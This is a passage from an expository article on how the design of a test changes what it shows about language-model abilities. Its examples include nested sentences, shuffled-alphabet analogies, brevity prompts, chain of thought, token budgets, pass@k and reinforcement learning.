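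The linguists Vittoria Dentella, Evelina Leivada and their colleagues object to using probabilities at all, as Millière (2024) recounts in *Language Models as Models of Language*. They argue that the comparison with people is unfair, because nobody can measure the same probabilities in a person. They add that a sentence either breaks a rule of grammar or doesn't, regardless of the sentence it is compared with. Millière answers that when two sentences differ in only one feature, a model's preference between them shows whether it is sensitive to that feature.

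The choice of method has already changed one published conclusion. Dentella and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical and found low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias toward "yes". Jennifer Hu and others then tested language models on the same material by comparing the probabilities the models gave to sentences. The models had perfect or near-perfect scores on most constructions, but not on deeply nested sentences, where people also did little better than guessing. Asking models directly can also work. In another study that Millière describes, GPT-3 rated sentences on a five-point scale, and its ratings closely matched those of adults.

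### Nested sentences and the instructions people receive

A probability comparison can still miss an ability if the model has no context for the task. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are…", "are" agrees with "keys" and "holds" agrees with "man". Choosing the right verb forms requires keeping track of one clause inside another, an ability many linguists consider central to human language.

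*Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities that models gave to the right and wrong forms of each verb in sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are…". The English transformers were four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa, which uses the words on both sides of a gap. Without "near the cabinet", the models almost always preferred "holds" to "hold". With those three words, they fell below chance on this inner verb for at least one combination of singular and plural nouns. All of them failed when the middle noun was singular and the other two were plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets…". The models usually chose the right form of the outer verb, "are", even though it was further from its noun.

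People had done better than chance on such sentences in an earlier experiment by the same group. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers' handling of syntax is more brittle than people's.

Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people tested had received instructions, training with examples, and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. He gave DeepMind's Chinchilla two or eight example sentences before each question. Lappin (2026) reports in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that with two examples, a version with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. A version with 70 billion parameters beat people on almost all of the nested structures, and both versions improved further with eight examples.

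Lampinen also reanalyzed the data from the earlier human experiment. Millière reports that even after training, people seemed to do little better than guessing the first few times they encountered the hardest structures. So a person's average score partly reflected practice during the test.

Chinchilla is larger than GPT-2 and was trained more recently, which may have helped, so this was not strictly a retest of the same model. But size alone is unlikely to explain the result, because GPT-3, which has 25 times as many parameters as the smaller Chinchilla model, did no better than chance on the difficult condition in BIG-Bench. The two examples probably didn't teach Chinchilla English grammar either, since they contained less information than the instructions people received. More plausibly, they showed it what kind of sentence to continue. If so, the original test was poor at detecting the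 model's grammatical ability, and the comparison with people was unfair.

This result covers only the choice of a verb form, which is one part of understanding a nested sentence. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) asked models who did what to whom in sentences with one to six nested clauses. Half the sentences were plausible, and half had the same structure but an unlikely meaning, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." Without extra reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 80% of questions correctly with one nested clause and between 24% and 52% with six.

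The models did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences with one or two nested clauses. From three clauses on, they did better on plausible sentences, and at six the difference was more than nine percentage points. This suggests that they increasingly relied on what usually happens in the world instead of on sentence structure. A model might therefore choose "holds" correctly but fail to identify who is holding what.

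*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) raises a more general objection to excusing a model's failures in this way. People struggle with sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", and linguists attribute this to limited memory and time, not to ignorance of the grammar. According to the paper, there is no reason to expect more time or working memory to change how current models handle such sentences, so the distinction between knowing the grammar (competence) and using it (performance) does not apply to models as it does to people.

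The evidence does not support the claim about time. Models were more accurate when Madhusudan and colleagues let them reason before answering, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet this meant turning on a setting in the same model. The models still made some of the same errors in favor of plausible meanings, and sometimes refused to report an implausible relationship. But the objection is right that causes of failure in people may not carry over to models. Lampinen's examples gave Chinchilla context for the task, not extra time or memory.

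### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Few people would say that getting used to an experiment is part of knowing grammar, so the dispute over nested sentences is easier to resolve than a dispute about analogies, in which the two sides disagree about what the ability includes.

A typical letter-string problem shows a b c d changing to a b c e and asks for the matching change to i j k l. Most people answer i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) reported that GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on most of their analogy tasks, including letter strings, and concluded that it had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without examples.

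The usual order of the alphabet appears very often in training data, so a model might solve such a problem by recalling familiar sequences. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore used the same kind of rule with a made-up alphabet, where the answers are unfamiliar, and also increased the step between letters from one to two. One such alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j r. If x y l k becomes x y l w, then b f z t should become b f z n, because n follows t in this order. With a step of two, x y l k becomes x y l b and b f z t becomes b f z j.

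In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger test with 263 people and three models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They made 28 alphabets by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and others from symbols that are not letters. On simple problems, people stayed accurate with the new alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. On more complex problems, both people and models did badly even with the normal alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell argued that a system with a robust ability to reason by analogy should do about as well on the new versions as on the old ones. Their standard fits the stricter sense of reasoning, in which a rule has to work whatever the wording or symbols.

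To rule out other explanations, the researchers tried several prompts and used the one that worked best for the models. They also asked the models for the letter before or after a given one in each alphabet. The models mostly answered correctly, so they seemed to understand what "next" meant in an unfamiliar order. In a separate task with grids of digits, replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people or models, but moving the blank space lowered the models' scores and not people's. A detail that should not have mattered could therefore change a model's result, even when unfamiliar symbols were not the problem.

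Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled-alphabet problems also require counting, because a model has to convert letters into positions in the list, and that language models were known to count poorly. They retested GPT-4 with the ability to write and run computer code. It used code to find the letters' positions, although the prompt did not mention code or positions. It did about as well as people with code, but much worse without it. Its correct answers usually came with an accurate explanation of the rule. Of its errors, 46% followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

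This shows that GPT-4 could solve the problems under some conditions, but not that counting had caused the earlier failures, because the two versions of the test differed in more than code. The prompt without code told GPT-4 to give only the answer, whereas with code it usually wrote out its reasoning first. The temperature also differed, and when GPT-4 declined to answer in the version with code, the researchers ran it again until it answered. Writing out the steps might have been enough by itself for GPT-4 to solve the problems. A cleaner test would have printed each letter's position next to it and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

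Even if counting was the obstacle, it might be part of the ability, since people solving these problems also have to track how many steps to take through the alphabet. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb and colleagues, arguing that this tracking is trivial for a person looking at the list but hard for a model that can't count reliably. That explains why the tracking affects people and models differently, but not why it is separate from analogy. It is separate if analogy is only recognizing that two changes follow the same rule. But if analogy includes carrying out the rule on unfamiliar material, then finding positions is part of it, and GPT-4 lacked that part under the simple prompt. Lewis and Mitchell tested simple prompts because the original claim was about them, so their result still counts against that claim.

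The shuffled alphabet and counting do not stop every newer model. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five recent models on 1,200 problems from the test that Webb and colleagues had used. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, solved 99.2% with a step of one and 97.3% with a step of two. People in the earlier study had solved 51.5% with a step of two. At its low setting, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% with a step of one, so the amount of reasoning still affected its accuracy.

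The other models' results varied widely. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, solved 58.7% of the problems with a step of one but only 29.5% with a step of two. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B solved 62.7% overall with a step of two, but only 3% of the problems that required replacing an out-of-order letter, a specific difficulty that the overall score hides. Long and colleagues do not report whether the models could run code, so their results do not show what had limited GPT-4.

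*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a high reasoning setting. Two, both Claude models, made no mistakes in either condition. Counting letters differs from finding positions in a shuffled alphabet, but a general inability to count is no longer a plausible explanation for errors on that task by models like these.

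### A prompt for nonsense questions

In the retests of nested sentences and analogies, models succeeded where they had failed before. A 2022 retest of GPT-3 shows that a prompt can seem to fix a failure when it has fixed only part of the problem.

Early users had noticed that GPT-3 often gave a serious answer to a question that made no sense. This might have been because it couldn't tell sense from nonsense, or because nothing in the prompt suggested that it could object. A LessWrong forum user called rictic told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense questions and to answer questions about things that had really happened. According to rictic, it could then often tell the two kinds of question apart.

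The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was instead separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. The two explanations make the same predictions for ordinary sensible questions and for bizarre nonsense, so to tell them apart, Davis (2022) wrote a set of questions that included many unusual but sensible ones. He also noticed that "yo be real" is a natural reply to a sensible question that nobody could be expected to answer, so he added "I don't know" as an option and put three examples in the prompt.

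GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when Davis asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, a strange question with an easy answer. It gave the same reply when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. But it correctly rejected a question about the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster and said it didn't know Amos's mother's name. When it gave a substantive answer, it was right five times and wrong twice.

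Davis also asked GPT-3 some of the questions using rictic's original prompt. GPT-3 again replied "yo be real" to the questions that had drawn that reply before, but it gave wrong answers to those it had previously answered with "I don't know". The option to admit ignorance had therefore prevented some false answers but had not stopped GPT-3 from dismissing sensible questions.

Davis judged that GPT-3 told the three categories apart better than chance but was "certainly not reliable", and he noted that his sample was very small. The first failures were partly due to prompts that gave GPT-3 no reason to object, so they were weak evidence that it couldn't recognize nonsense at all. The new prompt didn't show that it could recognize nonsense reliably, because GPT-3 also rejected questions that made sense. Li and colleagues' paired car-wash questions guard against the same mistake by including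 cases in which the rule should not apply.

### Shorter answers from larger models

A retest can also change which of two models looks better. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters outperformed models with about 70 billion or more, by an average of 28.4 percentage points.

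Hakim's explanation is that larger models write too much and introduce mistakes as they elaborate. To test it, he gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models again, this time with instructions to be brief. For mathematics, the limit was 50 words. The median length of the large models' answers fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. The small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points. The effect differed greatly between benchmarks:

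| Benchmark | Problems | Small models' lead, usual prompt | Small models' lead, brief answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13 | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics exams) | 11 | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 29 | 56.0 points | 21.6 points |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 34 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |

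On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, the large models overtook the small ones. Hakim concludes that these reversals prove large models have superior abilities that the usual prompts hide, but the evidence is weaker than that because the two reversals rest on 13 and 11 problems, and brevity made no real difference on BoolQ. The overall improvement is probably an upper estimate, as Hakim acknowledges, because the four large models had a bigger disadvantage under the usual prompt than large models in general.

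He chose the 115 problems on which small models had done better, and some of them must have been there by luck, so almost any change to the prompt would have narrowed the gap. But luck probably explains only part of the change, because it should also have raised the small models' original scores, and those scores barely fell afterward.

The scoring may explain more. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer", while the brief prompt told the model to give a letter and one sentence of explanation. If the scoring program could not find a clear answer, it marked the response wrong. A large model that explained the right answer without naming its letter could therefore have been marked wrong under the usual prompt but right under the brief one. The gap moved by 34 to 53 points on the multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 21 on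 GSM8K, where the answer is a number, and almost nothing on BoolQ, where both prompts asked for yes or no. We would expect this pattern if the instruction to give a letter caused much of the change. Hakim checked 200 responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly, but they were drawn at random from all the models' responses, not specifically from the large models' failures on the 115 problems.

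To separate the two explanations, a researcher could ask for a letter in both prompts and limit the length in only one. Either way, the large models' low scores on these problems seem partly due to the test. The result does not mean that short answers are better in general. When Hakim asked for the answer alone, the large models scored 61.7%, lower than with brief reasoning. In Jo's car-wash experiments, instructions that led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to put its conclusion first made its answers worse.

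### When a better result is misleading

In Hakim's study, the new prompt may have helped by specifying the form of the answer. A prompt can also give away part of the answer. Lampinen's two example sentences showed Chinchilla what the task was, and a model that knew no grammar could have gained little from them. But if an example had shared the test sentence's nouns and verbs, the model could have copied the verb. One way to check for this is to give the same prompt to a model that almost certainly lacks the ability. If that model also passes, the prompt has raised *g*.

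Trying many prompts can make a model look more able than it is, even if none of the prompts contains a hint. A model that guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If a researcher tries 50 prompts and each produces a fresh set of guesses, the chance that at least one reaches 15 is 1 − 0.979⁵⁰, or about 65%. A researcher who reports only the best result will then probably credit the model with an ability it doesn't have. The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report the score on another. Choosing the best prompt matters less when the model still fails, as it did in Lewis and Mitchell's experiment, because the choice can only have helped the model.

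Developmental psychologists have faced the same problem with infants. In a classic test of whether children understand false beliefs, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone else moves it. The child is then asked where the character will look for it. Most children younger than about four point to where the object really is. Answering requires language and self-control, so in the 2000s psychologists began to measure only where infants looked, or for how long. Several studies reported that children in their second year already expected the character to look in the wrong place. The harder test seemed to have hidden the ability for years. Later attempts to repeat some of these findings failed or gave mixed results, and psychologists still disagree about what infants understand.

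An easier test is therefore not necessarily more accurate. Looking times are an indirect measure, and an infant might look longer at a scene for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Similarly, word frequency or sentence length might cause a small difference in the probabilities that a model gives to two sentences. Researchers can repeat a test far more easily on a language model than on an infant, with new sentences and with the misleading cues reversed.

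*Competence and performance revised* (2025) argues that some of the extra skills children need for a test also shape the ability being tested as it develops. For example, working out what a speaker means by a question may help children learn to understand other minds. A test that doesn't require such a skill can show what a child understands now, but a theory that leaves the skill out may not explain how the child came to understand it.

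## The same model given more computation or more attempts

A tester can also keep the question and the scoring rule the same but give the model more computation or more attempts. The parameters don't change, so if the model then succeeds, the first test may have allowed too little computation or too few attempts. But extra attempts also give the model more chances to be right by luck, which can make a pass less convincing.

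### Why written steps add power

A transformer runs through a fixed number of layers once to produce each token. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many can be done in sequence, with each using the result of the last. Writing intermediate steps loosens this limit because each token the model writes becomes input for another pass through all the layers.

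Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analyzed how writing tokens before answering changes what a transformer can compute. A person can follow a ball under one of five cups through a long list of swaps by remembering its position and updating it after each swap. Computer scientists call this kind of procedure a finite-state machine. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no transformer that answers immediately can simulate every such machine on inputs of any length, even with the best possible parameters. A transformer that writes enough tokens first can do it, for instance by noting the ball's position after each swap.

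The more tokens it writes, the harder the problems it can solve:

| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of *n* tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, which excludes some finite-state machines |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at most, and still not whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
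| About *n* | Every finite-state machine |
| About *n*² | Whether a route connects two points in such a network |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved what transformers can compute with written steps by having one imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, writing one token for each of the machine's steps. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

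These proofs concern idealized transformers and show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. An immediate answer can also be right when the input is short, because a network with many layers can do a few steps in a row. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and others, in which a longer chain of thought lets a network of fixed depth solve problems that would otherwise need more layers as they got longer. If a small model fails when it must answer immediately, its failure is weak evidence that the problem needs a larger model.

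### Written steps and thinking budgets

In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested how writing out intermediate steps affected the scores of Google's PaLM models on some of the hardest BIG-Bench tasks. They changed only the prompt, not the models. One task, "Web of Lies", has questions such as "Ann tells the truth. Ben says Ann lies. Cara says Ben tells the truth. Does Cara tell the truth?" With the usual prompt of five solved examples, PaLM scored about 50% at every size, the same as guessing. When the prompt led the models to write intermediate steps, scores rose smoothly with size, from about 45% for the smallest model to nearly 100% for the largest.

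Size made a difference on this task only when the models wrote out their steps, and doing so didn't help the smallest model. Anyone who saw only the first set of scores would have missed this. The answer depends only on whether the number of accusations of lying is odd or even, which a transformer could in principle work out in one pass. So the theoretical limit on immediate answers doesn't explain the first scores, and PaLM had apparently not learned to work out the answer that way.

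Testers can also control how long a recent model "thinks" before it answers. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with step-by-step reasoning generated by Google's Gemini. The model produces a special marker when it finishes thinking, so the researchers could shorten the thinking by inserting the marker early or lengthen it by blocking the marker and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to answer, but after "Wait" it reread the question and found three.

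On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, extra thinking raised the score from 15 of 30 problems (50%) to 17 (57%). With so few problems, that gain could easily be luck. The score rose by 3 points on a set of 198 graduate-level science questions and by 0.4 points on 500 competition problems. The AIME score levelled off after six extensions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Before training on the 1,000 examples, the same Qwen model had solved only 8 of the 30 AIME problems, so the training raised the score far more than adding "Wait" did.

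In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect without having the model write any extra text. They tested the model that Millière and Rathkopf used for the sentence about glow sticks in jars. It has 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers, and the tester can have it repeat the middle four layers any number of times. With 32 repetitions, a token passes through the equivalent of 132 layers.

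| Test | 1 repetition | 32 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics, with written steps) | 0% | 35% to 42%, depending on how strictly the program reads the answer |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 29% | 65% |
| SciQ (science facts) | 47% | 94% |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 49% | 59% |

HellaSwag scores came close to their peak after eight repetitions, while the mathematics scores kept rising. Testing this model with a single repetition is unfair, because its training used 32 on average. Geiping and colleagues therefore also trained a version that always ran the middle layers once. After each had trained on 180 billion tokens, the single-pass version solved about 2% of the mathematics problems and the repeating version solved about 10%, so the repetitions seem to have helped.

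A low limit on computation also hid what the model was learning. Between 180 billion and 800 billion tokens of training, its mathematics score more than tripled with 32 repetitions but stayed at zero with one. A tester who allowed only one repetition would have concluded that the extra training had taught the model no mathematics. However, *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each repetition makes an answer take longer and, in standard software, use more memory.

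### Agents with larger token budgets

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, often with tools such as a command line, so that it can act, see the result and try something else. Testers usually cap the total number of tokens an agent may read and write. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied the effect of raising this cap.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests in which agents could use up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a computer security task. The agents failed about 8% of the tasks with 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady gains require exponentially more tokens. An average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10.

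In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the work to other fields. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. They counted a score curve as flat if it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens when testing stopped.

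| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain | Still rising when testing stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Generally for newer models, not for the two oldest |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | For one or two of the six models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | For all six |
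| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | For some |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | For none |

The gains on FrontierMath are the least certain, because the test had only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also looked at two security benchmarks. On a set of 71 short tasks, all ten models they had data for were still improving at 50 million tokens. If a model's score is still rising at the largest token budget tested, that score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

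A performance curve can flatten for more than one reason. In "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step network attack, agents could use up to 100 million tokens. Three of the five models were still improving at the end of that budget, but the curves of the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had flattened. McFadyen and colleagues think that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

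More tokens help little if an agent has gone wrong early. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared two security benchmarks. On Cybench, success rose with spending. On BOTS v1, in which agents investigate records of an attack, the most expensive runs were not reliably better. The extra money often went to searches made after the agent had missed the crucial evidence.

A cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions. AISI also estimated the length of security task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. It was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Measured progress over the past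 year was also about 60% faster with the larger budget, because newer models gained more from it.

Recent progress doesn't necessarily come only from using more computation. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. Models may use more computation relative to what a person would cost for the same task, or they may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that models trained with more computation score higher at any given amount of test-time computation, and that every generation of models eventually levels off. It estimates that a developer who cuts training computation by a factor of 10 needs about 25 times as much computation at test time to make up for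 it.

### What repeated attempts can show

A tester can spend the same tokens on one long attempt or on several short ones. The blogger joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, observes that a single attempt typically reaches a plateau, but that shorter independent attempts can together match the performance of a longer one. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is

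1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts and a 95% chance in 300.

The same formula gives an upper limit on a model's success rate after a run of failures. If the model fails all *n* attempts, the largest *p* that still has a 5% chance of producing that result satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. This limit is close to 3/*n* for large *n* and never reaches zero. A hundred failures therefore put the success rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%. Jo's 20 failures on the bare car-wash question are consistent with a success rate of up to 14%.

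The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* finds that the number of tokens an agent needs for a particular task varies within a fairly narrow range. If every attempt stops well short of that range, the agent will probably fail them all, and a thousand failures will be little evidence of what it could do in one long attempt. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget into ten parts and counted a task as solved if any part succeeded, the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse because each short attempt had too few tokens.

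Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. For a benchmark, it is the average of this probability over all the problems. To estimate it for one problem, researchers usually draw *n* answers, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the correct ones, *c*. They then calculate the chance that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* include a correct one, which is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

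### What reinforcement learning adds

Pass@*k* is central to a dispute about how recent models became so much better at mathematics and programming. Developers start with a base model and train it with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make correct answers more likely. The dispute is over whether this training creates new reasoning abilities or makes the model use its existing ones more reliably.

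Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

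The curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. Training raises this chance to 80% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve half the problems. Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this. During one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the 256-attempt score fell. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could. Raising the trained model's temperature, to make its answers as varied as the base model's, did not close the gap.

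They also concluded that the trained models' lines of reasoning already existed in the base models, because the base models gave those answers fairly high probabilities. That check covered only two problems, so it is weaker evidence than the curves. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests it had learned something the base model lacked.

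The crossing does not always occur. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found the crossing on AIME problems for a model with 7 billion parameters, but a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model throughout. The paper also warns that pass@*k* depends on the settings used to sample the answers.

Wang, Li and colleagues (*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, 2026) argue that making single steps more reliable can create a new ability. They use the same arithmetic as janus did for a task of 100 steps. If training raises the success rate on each of five independent steps from 30% to 70%, success on the whole problem rises from about 0.24% to about 17%. They invented four systems of algebra, so that the rules could not be in the training data, and trained models by reinforcement learning on single operations only.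 They then tested the models on chains of two to five operations. The trained models solved chains that they could not solve before, and the product of the single-step success rates predicted success on the whole chain well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the models worse at some individual skills.

One reason to doubt that reinforcement learning can create abilities is that a model that never solves a problem never earns a reward for it, so it has nothing to learn from. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a proof by Foster and others that, in many cases, the base model must already produce good answers some of the time. But in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, producing good answers some of the time on single steps was enough for the models to improve on the chains.

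Whether the chains are a new ability depends on what it means to lack an ability. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model's success rate on it is below about 2.3%, the upper limit implied by 128 failures in a row. But a model with a success rate of 0.24% would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time. Yue and colleagues would count the problem as within the base model's reach after one success. If having an ability means succeeding reliably, the base model lacks it, and so does a trained model that still fails five times out of six.

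*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model solved after reinforcement learning but not before, when it always chose the most probable token. When the researchers sampled 64 varied answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its individual attempts were correct. Its first failures on these problems were a poor measure of what it could do. The paper attributes most of the effect of short training to the layout of answers, but finds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning when the model has room to improve. These findings fit both the early results and the later exceptions better than the claim that reinforcement learning never adds anything.

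### Lucky answers and the need for a checker

With enough attempts, even a random guesser will pass. Every answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a question with four options, it has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. A high pass@*k* is evidence of ability only if it is well above what guessing would produce with the same number of attempts.

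Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the written reasoning behind rare successes. They found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school mathematics problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Leaving out one unclear case, they found a sound solution to five of six similar AIME problems. Most of these successes were therefore not lucky guesses. Programming problems need less of this checking, because a program that passes a good set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

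A correct answer among a hundred is also of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is. Taking the most common answer works only if the right one is the most common. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts only make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen. McFadyen and colleagues measured what a checker adds by letting models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with software feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it. Even the smaller gain is an overestimate, because a question counted as solved if any submission was right, even one the model later replaced.

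AISI reports that extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work, as in programming, security and mathematics. If a model solves a programming problem in 5% of attempts, it can solve it about 95% of the time when given 60 attempts and a reliable set of tests. For Harding and Sharadin, whether a model has a capability can depend on the software around it. By their definition, this model could have the capability when it runs with the tests, even if it lacks the capability when it has only one attempt.

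## The same problem made larger

Making a problem larger without changing its rule can expose a model that has only memorized the short cases, or whose method fails beyond a certain length. But a larger problem also takes more steps, so a model that has learned the rule has more chances to make a mistake. A failure can therefore mean that the model never learned the rule or that it could not apply the rule enough times in a row.

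### Four puzzles that can grow

The best-known experiment of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the basic rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* stacked disks to another of three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
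| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space, moving only forward | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Depends on the arrangement |

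The researchers mainly compared models that generate reasoning before answering with similar models that don't: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking setting on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 answers per model at each size, allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. The models had to write out all their moves and could not run code.

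On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the thinking models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

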